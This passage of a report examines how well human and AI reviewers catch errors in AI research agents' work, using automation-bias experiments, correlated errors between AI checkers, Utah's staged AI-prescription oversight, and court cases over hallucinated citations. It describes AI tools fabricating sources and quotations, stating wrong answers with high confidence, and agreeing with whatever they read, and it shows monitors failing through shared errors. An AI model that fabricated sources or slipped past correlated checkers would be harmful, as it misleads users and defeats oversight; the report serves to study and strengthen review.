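| Correlation between misses | Both miss the error | At least one catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

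If the correlation between two reviewers' errors is 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. Two analysts who both open the cited accounts, see the €40 million and move on would have a correlation close to 1. A colleague who adds up the subsidiaries' debts without having seen the report's total is much less likely to repeat the mistake.

Two reviewers who don't have time to check everything should usually divide the claims between them. If both independently check the same 40 claims, they have a 0.17 chance of catching the debt error (0.2 × 0.84). If each checks a different 40, the chance is 0.24 (0.4 × 0.6). Having both reviewers check the same claim makes sense mainly when the claim is especially important.

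### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the analyst checks 40 random claims and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all the claims were wrong, a perfect reviewer would find none in the sample with a probability of about (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/40, or 7.5%. This is an example of what statisticians call the rule of three, in which the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n* after *n* checks that find no errors.

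In a report of 200 claims, the 7.5% bound is 15 wrong claims. (An exact calculation gives 12, because the 40 sampled claims are a fifth of the report.) A reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.6 would notice only 60% of the errors in the sample, so the bound rises to 7.5% ÷ 0.6, or 12.5%, which means a report that passed the check could still contain up to 25 wrong claims.

One of the 200 claims in the lender's report is wrong, an error rate of 0.5%, which is far below either bound. If this analyst checked a random sample of 40 claims, there would be an 88% chance of finding no error. Even a perfect reviewer would have to check 190 claims to have a 95% chance of finding the error.

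Random samples are more useful for judging the agent than for clearing a single report. A lender that checks 40 random claims in each of 50 memos has checked 2,000. If the reviewer finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate falls to 0.15% for a perfect reviewer, or 0.25% for one who catches 60% of errors. The bound applies only to the kind of memo sampled, so 50 memos on single companies provide little evidence of how the agent handles a group with five subsidiaries.

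### Random samples and samples by consequence

If the analyst starts with the claims that would change the decision, the debt figure is near the top of the list, so the analyst is certain to check it. The chance of catching the error is then the analyst's sensitivity, 0.6, which is five times the chance with the random sample. The analyst might also need to check only ten claims. At the 25 minutes per claim that Huang and colleagues recorded, ten claims take about four hours and 40 take nearly 17.

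Reviewers can use the time saved for better checks. Recalculating the debt from all five sets of accounts takes longer than opening the cited page, but it is much more likely to expose the error.

Ranking claims can also miss errors, because the analyst decides what matters before knowing what is wrong. A note about a lender's right to demand early repayment might look like background and never get checked. And because the top-ranked claims aren't representative, finding no errors in them doesn't establish the error rate for the rest of the report.

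The analyst could combine the two by checking the 20 most important claims and 20 random ones from the other 180. The analyst would then have a 0.6 chance of catching an error in an important claim and about a 0.07 chance of catching one in any other claim. Auditors often do something similar, testing every item above a set value and sampling the rest. For a single credit memo, most of the effort should go to the important claims, and the random checks mainly show whether the ranking has missed something.

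### Doctors given wrong advice

These calculations treat sensitivity as fixed, but it depends on what reviewers have seen before they judge. Automation bias (too little scrutiny of a machine's output) can lower it greatly. Most of the controlled evidence comes from medicine.

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate comes from a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI product had made. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem credible. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

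| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong. The suggestions came from the researchers rather than a real product, and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong. The study therefore shows how radiologists respond to bad advice but doesn't measure how often they would receive it at work.

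Experience protected readers better in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it, while very experienced readers' stayed at 63.3%. Each figure rests on only 30 readings, too few to establish that experts are immune.

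Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to supervising a research agent, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, an AI system that plans a search of medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judges whether it has found enough, searches again if not, and answers with citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

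With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, and 17 of those 23 changes came after CORA had given a wrong answer.

The citations made a large difference to when physicians changed their minds:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
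|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to citations. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians rating them saw support in at least one source, and on 65.8% of the others. But the same habit led the physicians to give up correct answers in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong answer seemed well supported. Anyone who checks a report by opening its sources could be misled in the same way, since a genuine passage that appears to fit can make a wrong claim more persuasive than it would be with no source.

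The case numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers had supportive citations. Physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer may have been more willing to see support in its sources. CORA also ran on Llama-4 Scout, an older open model. A stronger model would probably give fewer wrong answers, but its wrong answers could be just as persuasive.

A reviewer who corrects an agent's facts may still accept a decision based on the wrong ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, the AI sometimes gave a wrong risk estimate. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, the trainees still changed the patient's treatment plan to match the wrong estimate. A credit analyst could likewise correct a wrong debt figure and leave the agent's recommendation unchanged.

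Not every trial found large effects. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. In 12 of those 120, a pathologist did worse by adopting the AI's error, which is 10% of the observations in which the AI was wrong and 0.2% of all assisted observations. The 10% is more useful for judging the reviewers, since the 0.2% is low mainly because the AI was usually right.

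Comparable experiments with lawyers and auditors are scarce. In the interview study *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), some public defenders said that misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One said that AI research tools often cite real cases for principles the cases do not contain, a problem this lawyer had found by reading a case in full. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed and was on the right subject would be in much the same position as the physicians who saw support for CORA's wrong answers.

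### Why attention fails

Reviewers have limited attention and tend to give less of it to a source that is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey explained over-reliance on machines this way in a 2010 review of aviation, medicine and the military, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). It may be sensible for an analyst with a dozen files open to spend less time checking a dependable agent, but the analyst is then least attentive when the agent makes a serious mistake.

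Rare errors ought to make this worse, since a long run of correct work gives the reviewer little practice at finding faults. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, but the pathologists in the lung trial rarely followed the AI's mistakes even though it made few. That trial did not vary how often the AI was wrong, so it can't show whether the pathologists would have done better with more frequent errors.

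People can also miss something large because they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recounts an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. A reviewer checking citations may likewise miss that the agent opened only one of five sets of accounts.

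Time pressure seems to affect the size of mistakes more than their number. For *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. In about 7% of 560 assessments, experts switched from the correct side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side after wrong advice. This rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but under pressure their estimates were further from the truth. The researchers had too little data for a formal statistical test, so this describes their sample rather than an established effect.

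Fluent writing is a plausible cause of misplaced trust, but the evidence for it is thinner. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* treats it as a fact that fluent explanations make AI advice seem more credible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it reviewed did not test this directly. Park and colleagues found that readers reported fewer errors when the AI's reasoning used confident wording, although their participants were not professionals.

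An agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked AI systems for verdicts on Indian contract law and counted wrong verdicts given with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The rate of these high-confidence errors was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied rules from before a change in the law, while reporting an average confidence of 9.1. A lawyer who checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed those mistakes.

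Over a longer period, reviewers' sensitivity could fall because they lose skill. In the mammography study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Analysts gain such experience partly by building debt schedules themselves, which firms now give to agents. If junior staff only review finished memos, a firm may have fewer experienced reviewers in ten years. None of these experiments followed the same people over time, so this is a reasonable worry rather than a measured effect. A lender can guard against this loss of skill by having people write some memos without the agent, which would also provide human work to compare with the agent's.

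### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers can protect their judgment by forming it before they see the agent's, but the experiments suggest that this protection is limited. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study and the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* all recorded their own answers first, and some still switched from correct answers to wrong ones.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found the same in radiography. Participants interpreted images before and after seeing the AI's decision and a heatmap of the image areas behind it. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 among students. These losses were smaller than those in the mammography study, where the suggestion appeared with the image. But the tasks and readers also differed, so the comparison does not show that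 judging first reduced the losses.

In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it as a first or a second opinion. This result concerns overall diagnosis, so it does not show which order protects better when the AI is wrong.

Judging first also leaves a record. If an analyst writes down a debt total and later adopts the agent's, a colleague can ask why. But judging first takes time, so it is practical only for the few claims that decide the outcome.

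The judgment also has to be based on the evidence. A first estimate based on the five sets of accounts would have exposed the agent's error, but one based on last year's debt ratio would have repeated it.

### Planted errors, protected time and warnings

If a firm's reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, their measured sensitivity is 0.6, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.72. The firm can use that figure in the detection formula instead of a guess.

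Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, because they know that any report could contain one, but none of the experiments above tested this. Reviewers may learn to find altered numbers and still miss an omitted document, so the planted errors should cover every type that matters to the firm. The firm also has to make sure no one uses the altered reports for real decisions.

Protected time is a sensible remedy, though *Stuck on Suggestions* gives no reason to expect it to stop people from following wrong advice. Using AI well can also take longer than working without it. In an earlier randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. If a lender cuts the hours for a credit memo because the agent drafts it in minutes, the analyst may lose the time they would have spent improving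 it.

Warnings and explanations take less effort, but they have worked poorly in tests. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and showing them visual explanations did not remove the effect. A notice at the top of a report saying "AI can make mistakes" is unlikely to work better.

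### A second AI as checker

A second AI system can check all 200 claims without fatigue, so it solves the problem of coverage. How much sensitivity it adds depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the agent.

AI models often make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Better models still make fewer mistakes in total, but a second model is less likely to catch those that remain.

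A common response is to use a checker from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. They gave pairs of models the same true and false claims and measured how often both accepted a false one. The rate was 13.3% of false claims when measured from the models' written answers.

They also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type, the share was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within them.

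The formula shows why the benefit is so small. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. At a correlation of 0.36, both miss 9.8%. At 0.26, both miss 8.2%. If the checker from the other family is slightly worse and misses 25%, the figure rises to 9.5%, which erases nearly all of the gain. Individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A firm should therefore test pairs of checkers on its own documents, choose based on how many errors both miss, and give little weight to who developed them.

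Using more checkers of the same kind also adds little. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading AI judges carried about as much independent information as two. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of AI judge and found that the two tended to make errors in the same places. The language models repeated nearly all of one cheaper judge's confident errors, even when set to high effort. Some of the overlap may come from the human labels, because the raters sometimes disagreed.

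People and AI systems share mistakes as well. Chanda and colleagues' published counts imply that the physician's first answer was wrong in 215 of the 736 decisions and CORA's in 92. If those errors were independent, both would have been wrong about 27 times. Both were wrong 44 times, probably because some questions were hard for everyone. The physicians corrected none of the 44. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study also corrected none of the claims that they and the AI verifier had both misjudged.

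Asking a question in two opposite forms can expose some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two statements, that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A lender could ask its checker, in separate requests, whether group debt is above €250 million and whether it is below. This would catch a model that agrees with whatever it reads, but not one that has made the same calculation error as the agent and wrongly answers "below" both times.

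The second system is more useful if it does different work from the first. If the checker receives the report, it may follow the agent's reasoning to the same €200 million. If it receives only the five sets of accounts and a request to add up the outside debt, it would have to make a separate mistake to reach that figure. The audit agent that Queen and colleagues tested also had a different task from the agent that wrote the report. It searched the record of the run for conflicts with the report.

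### Utah's schedule for reducing review

A firm that starts by checking everything will want to know when it can check less. Utah has approved a numerical schedule for reducing review of one medical product. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI examines a patient's face scan and questionnaire and issues a first prescription for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and similar treatments, so its task is much narrower than research, but the schedule is still a useful example of how a regulator and a company agreed to replace full review with sampling.

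ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the stages as the company describes them:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
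| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect | None given |

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* matches this account. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) differs, describing one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

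The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months, makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system, and is not a state endorsement. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A severe adverse event returns the system to full human review.

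If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three, assuming they recognise every error. If two physicians together recognise 84% of errors, the upper bound is 3.6%. After 500 cases with no serious error found, it is 0.6% for a reviewer who recognises every error and 1% for a single physician who recognises 60%.

So the second stage can rule out a serious error that affects one patient in 50, but not one that affects one in 1,000. The rarer error has a 39% chance of occurring at least once among 500 patients. Since a physician with a sensitivity of 0.6 would miss 40% of such errors, the overall chance of finding one in the sample is 26%.

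In the third stage, a particular wrong prescription has a 10% chance of entering the sample and, at the same sensitivity, a 6% chance of being detected. Reviewers also check every side effect and escalation, but this only helps with mistakes that somebody notices and reports. A patient who receives a harmless but useless cream may stop using the app without reporting a problem.

If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the result matches the 95% target, but the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because a physician who sees the AI's prescription first may accept a wrong one. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the company says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, and this automation bias could account for some of that agreement.

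Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows how much an agreement rate can depend on how it is counted. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first did not approve, and at least one of the two agreed with 97% of all the recommendations. Because the second physician did not review the renewals that the first had approved, this procedure could only raise the rate. A fairer test would also send some of the approved cases to a second physician.

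The state has since changed Doctronic's schedule in a way that other firms could copy. Originally, the company could apply to move on after 250 prescriptions in total, which could have been mostly for common drugs, with only a handful for a riskier one. It now needs 250 in each group of medications. If all 250 in a group are clean, the upper bound on the error rate for that group is 1.2%.

A lender could set its own schedule along these lines, counting single companies and groups with subsidiaries separately and restarting the count when the vendor changes the model. Unlike Utah, it could not rely on outcomes to catch mistakes, because a company with too much debt can keep up its payments for years after the lender approves the loan. A skin reaction to an acne cream appears within days or weeks.

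## Errors that passed review, and who was held responsible

The best-documented failures of review come from the courts, partly because errors there can surface quickly. A lawyer who cites an invented case may find out within days, because the other side will try to look it up, while a lender may take years to discover that a credit memo was wrong.

The five cases below date from 2025 and 2026. The published record does not establish that a research agent did the work in any of them. The tools ranged from citation formatting to an AI search product, and in one case the lawyer denied using AI. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who submitted AI errors to courts were most often using chatbots. The cases are still relevant to research agents because in each one a person signed or approved a document without checking its sources.

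### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte to independently review whether the system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework worked as intended. Under the framework, jobseekers can lose welfare payments if they don't meet their obligations. Deloitte's final report was dated July 2025.

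In August, a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had found. The report cited two books that, according to their supposed author, did not exist, and a journal article that appeared not to exist. It also gave a real article the wrong title. The journalist wrote that Deloitte had used this article to justify a principle of system design, when the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Fortune (2025) adds that the report contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

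Deloitte said it had used generative AI for two publishing tasks, summarising a legal case and completing and formatting citations. It said the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to specific AI tools for analysing computer code. Deloitte acknowledged it had not followed its own policy on telling the client about AI use.

The department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance", but its published correspondence with Deloitte does not identify who checked the citations before delivery. A model can invent the missing part of an incomplete reference when formatting it, but a firm may not think this work needs review because it looks clerical.

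The department demanded the final instalment back. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. The correspondence mentions no penalty for any individual or for the maker of the AI tools.

After a review under its chief risk officer, Deloitte corrected the references and the summary of the court case, and maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. The conclusions may be right despite the false references, but Deloitte was judging its own work, and readers of the original report could not have checked the legal analysis against sources that did not exist.

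### Two cases before the English High Court

The High Court's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) deals with two unrelated cases in which lawyers put invented judgments before a court.

In one case, a trainee barrister drafted a claim for a man who wanted a London council to house him while it reviewed his application. The claim cited five judgments that did not exist. It also stated that the council had a duty to provide accommodation during a review, although the statute provides only that the council "may" do so.

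The barrister worked for a law centre, a charity that did not usually check the cases barristers cited. The council's solicitor could not find the five judgments and asked for copies. A month later, the law centre replied without supplying copies and called the citations "cosmetic errors". The barrister had drafted the reply and the law centre's solicitor had approved it.

A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The High Court later referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators, but it never established where the five fake cases came from. The barrister denied using AI tools, then suggested that she might have relied on AI summaries in internet search results without recognising them. The court said that either she had deliberately included fake citations or she had used AI and her denial was untruthful. Either could have justified contempt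 proceedings, but the court did not start them, partly because she was so junior and questions about her supervision remained unanswered.

The second case was an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank and a related company. The client researched the law himself, using public AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources. His solicitor relied on this research in a witness statement without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the quoted words or support the argument.

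A barrister had also seen the documents and advised against making the application, but had not pointed out the false citations. The judge who received the documents noticed them, and one of the invented decisions was attributed to her. The High Court referred the solicitor to his regulator. It made no order against the maker of any AI tool in either case.

### A Delaware firm with an AI policy

Richards, Layton & Finger, a Delaware law firm, had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees when one of its partners filed a brief with false citations in January 2026. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a commentator's account (Brinsa, 2026), the partner chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search product the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to help draft and condense his arguments, left the citation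 check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the cases himself.

Five days later, the other side told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The partner filed a corrected version the next day. The judge explained in a July order (Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*) that the corrected version removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. For example, it still cited a real decision for a principle about fiduciaries' financial interests, although that decision concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit, so checking only that the decision existed would not have caught the error.

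The partner had blamed a mistake in the paralegal's check. The judge rejected this defence because a lawyer cannot delegate the duties of candour and reasonable inquiry to a paralegal or an AI program.

In November, the court ordered the partner to pay $2,500 personally. It did not sanction the firm, because the firm's training and its rule that an experienced lawyer must review AI output counted as exceptional circumstances. Brinsa mentions no consequence for Perplexity. The partner's clients had already won their dispute.

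### A decision to prosecute a child

Two people at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, approved a decision that relied on an invented case. In October 2025, the CPS decided to charge a boy over an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. His solicitors asked for a review. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), a senior prosecutor decided in April 2026 to continue, and the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later.

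The senior prosecutor's written record of the decision referred three times to a Court of Appeal judgment that does not exist. The boy's lawyers discovered this after the CPS disclosed the record in October. The Chief Crown Prosecutor had also approved the decision, but evidently either did not look up the case or did not act on the result.

The High Court found the Crown Prosecution Service's use of a fictitious case "unsatisfactory" but held that it did not affect the outcome (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). The prosecutor said she had meant a different, real decision. The judgment does not settle whether AI was involved, but the Guardian, cited by Bot Mutiny, understood that the false citation came from an AI response to an internet search.

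The CPS already required people to check AI output, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), an account of the Guardian's report in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес. Afterwards, the CPS held an internal review and reminded staff to cite case law only from reliable legal sources. It had admitted to false citations in an extradition case earlier in the year, so the rule had failed at least once before.

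### How the errors came to light

In all five cases, an academic, a judge or an opposing lawyer outside the organisation found the error. The opposing lawyers had a strong reason to look for mistakes, and the academic knew the field well enough to recognise that the references were wrong.

A credit memo has no such reader. The lender's analyst writes it for a committee that shares the lender's interests, and the borrower is unlikely to complain that the memo understates its debt. Audit files are also mostly private. Outsiders do read auditors' public work, and *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of* (Hale, 2026) describes AI hallucinations in a KPMG report. But that report was about AI and was not an audit, so it is weak evidence about errors in KPMG's audit files.

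The first correction was often inadequate. In *Lacey v State Farm*, a case that the High Court summarises, the California court questioned two citations. The lawyers corrected those two but resubmitted the brief with many other false citations. Lawyers at K&L Gates, a large international firm, had failed to check research that others had sent them. A reviewer who finds one invented source should therefore read and recheck every source in the document.

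An evasive explanation can also be a separate offence. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who blamed false quotations on a draft filed by mistake and did not disclose that they came from AI. The US Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. The High Court includes an immediate, full and truthful explanation among the factors it considers when choosing a sanction.

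### What the database of court cases counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the best-known list of such cases. It contained 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Charlotin says *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list includes people who represented themselves, so its total is not a count of professional failures. It also counts cases rather than errors, so the claim against Qatar National Bank counts once, although it cited 18 judgments that did not exist.

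The list cannot yield an error rate, because two other numbers are unknown: how many filings people prepared with AI, and what share of the faulty ones reached the list. The calculation would be:

*share of AI-assisted filings with fabrications = recorded cases ÷ (share of faulty filings recorded × number of AI-assisted filings)*

The 2,334 cases on the list are compatible with very different error rates, as two hypothetical examples show. If people had prepared a million filings with AI and the list had captured half of the faulty ones, the error rate would be about 0.5%. If they had prepared only 100,000 and the list had captured one faulty filing in 20, the rate would be about 47%.

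Many faulty filings probably never reach Charlotin's list. The parties may settle before anyone checks the citations, or a judge may ignore a false citation that makes no difference to the result. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is strongest in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

A separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Закон і Бізнес reports that Lee thinks these could be a small fraction of the total, because many lower-court decisions are never published. But Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Neither list can settle the disagreement, because it is about cases the lists don't include.

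Charlotin recorded 462 new cases in the first quarter of this year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, which is plausible, but lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or judges may be commenting on fewer false citations. The latest figures could also rise as more decisions come to light.

Researchers can estimate an error rate more directly by examining all the documents instead of waiting for complaints. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) examined 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were hallucinated. Yin also found that journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of such errors. A comparable study of court filings would need a random sample that included filings nobody had challenged.

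### The moral crumple zone

The people who signed these documents took much of the blame, while the makers of the AI tools faced no reported penalty. Such blame can be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

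One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had shaped their situation.

A professional who signs an agent's report could be in a similar position, but it depends on whether an ordinary check would have exposed the error. In the court cases, it usually would have:

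| Person | Ordinary check | Limits on their control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrister in the housing case | Search a free government database or visit a law library | A trainee who said nobody checked her written work; her chambers disputed that her supervision was inadequate | £2,000 in costs; referred to regulator |
| Solicitor in the housing case | Make the same search, at the latest after the council's letter | Ran an overstretched charity | Referred to regulator; his law centre paid £2,000 |
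| Paralegal in the housing case | Ask the barrister for the cases, which she did repeatedly | Worked under the solicitor's instructions | Cleared |
| Solicitor in the bank case | Look up the client's citations | The court accepted none as an excuse | Referred to regulator |
| Partner in Delaware | Read the cited decisions | Chose the tool and signed the brief | Paid $2,500 |

The courts held that the lawyers could and should have checked. The High Court said that a lack of access to textbooks and paid databases would have been only marginal mitigation for the barrister, because she could have searched the National Archives website. It also compared AI research to the work of a trainee, which a lawyer must check before relying on it. AFP reports that a US judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse".

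The charge of unfairness is weak in these cases, because looking up a case takes minutes and the lawyers did not need to understand how the AI worked. The courts also considered how much control each person had. The paralegal at first appeared responsible because she had sent the "cosmetic errors" email. Internal emails and notes of calls later showed that she had followed instructions, and the High Court found her blameless. A good audit trail could protect a junior analyst in the same way, by recording who made each decision.

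People with less control over the work were sometimes still held responsible for its errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a federal case in Delaware involving three lawyers. The local counsel had received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that all three had broken the rules of professional conduct but sanctioned only the other two.

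Elish's concern applies better to how organisations were treated. In Delaware, the firm avoided a penalty because of its policy and training, although these had not prevented the false brief. Sparing a firm that took real precautions is reasonable, and this partner had more control than anyone else over how he used the tool. But if courts reward firms for having a policy without asking whether staff have time to follow it, firms could avoid responsibility by writing better policies. The High Court warned that in future cases it may ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners have taken practical steps to ensure compliance. In the Deloitte case, by contrast, the firm repaid the money, and no individual is blamed in the published correspondence.

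The courts' reply is also weaker when the error is harder to find. The lender's analyst could have found the true debt by adding up the subsidiaries' accounts, so it would be fair to expect that check. But a clinician could open every source in a drug-safety summary and still not learn that the agent had missed a trial listed under the drug's older name. If the lender had given its analyst only an hour for the whole memo, blaming the analyst alone would shift responsibility away from whoever set that limit, which would be much closer to a moral crumple zone than anything the High Court had to decide.

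### Errors that rarely become cases

False citations are the most common error in the public record. *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, a small personal project by Burton, analysed 342 cases from an early version of Charlotin's database. About 91% involved invented cases or citations, and more than half of those also involved another kind of hallucination, such as a false quotation.

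Invented citations are the easiest errors to prove in AI-assisted work, but not necessarily the most common. If a judgment is missing from every legal database, the lawyer can hardly argue that it exists. To prove an omission, a critic has to know what the search should have found and show that it mattered. A method error may be visible only in working files that the client and the court never see. Yet when Fei and colleagues tested research agents, they found inadequate searching far more often than unsupported citations.

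Case reports also exclude the errors that reviewers caught before the work went out, so readers cannot tell from them whether failed reviews are typical or rare. The reports are an unreliable basis for comparing products, because the tool is often unknown, as it was in the housing case.

A firm can record the errors its reviewers correct and recheck a sample of finished work to find omissions and method errors that opponents are unlikely to report. These checks will matter more as the tools improve. If new agents invent fewer cases but still overlook or misread real ones, the number of court cases about agents' mistakes will fall faster than the number of mistakes.

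## Whether regulators and practitioners think this is enough

The courts punished lawyers for breaking duties that existed long before AI, and most regulators think such duties are enough for research agents too. Some researchers and firms doubt that people can meet these duties by reading every output, or that they can meet them without more help from the companies that build and buy the agents. Vendors tend to argue that their products already keep the professional in control.

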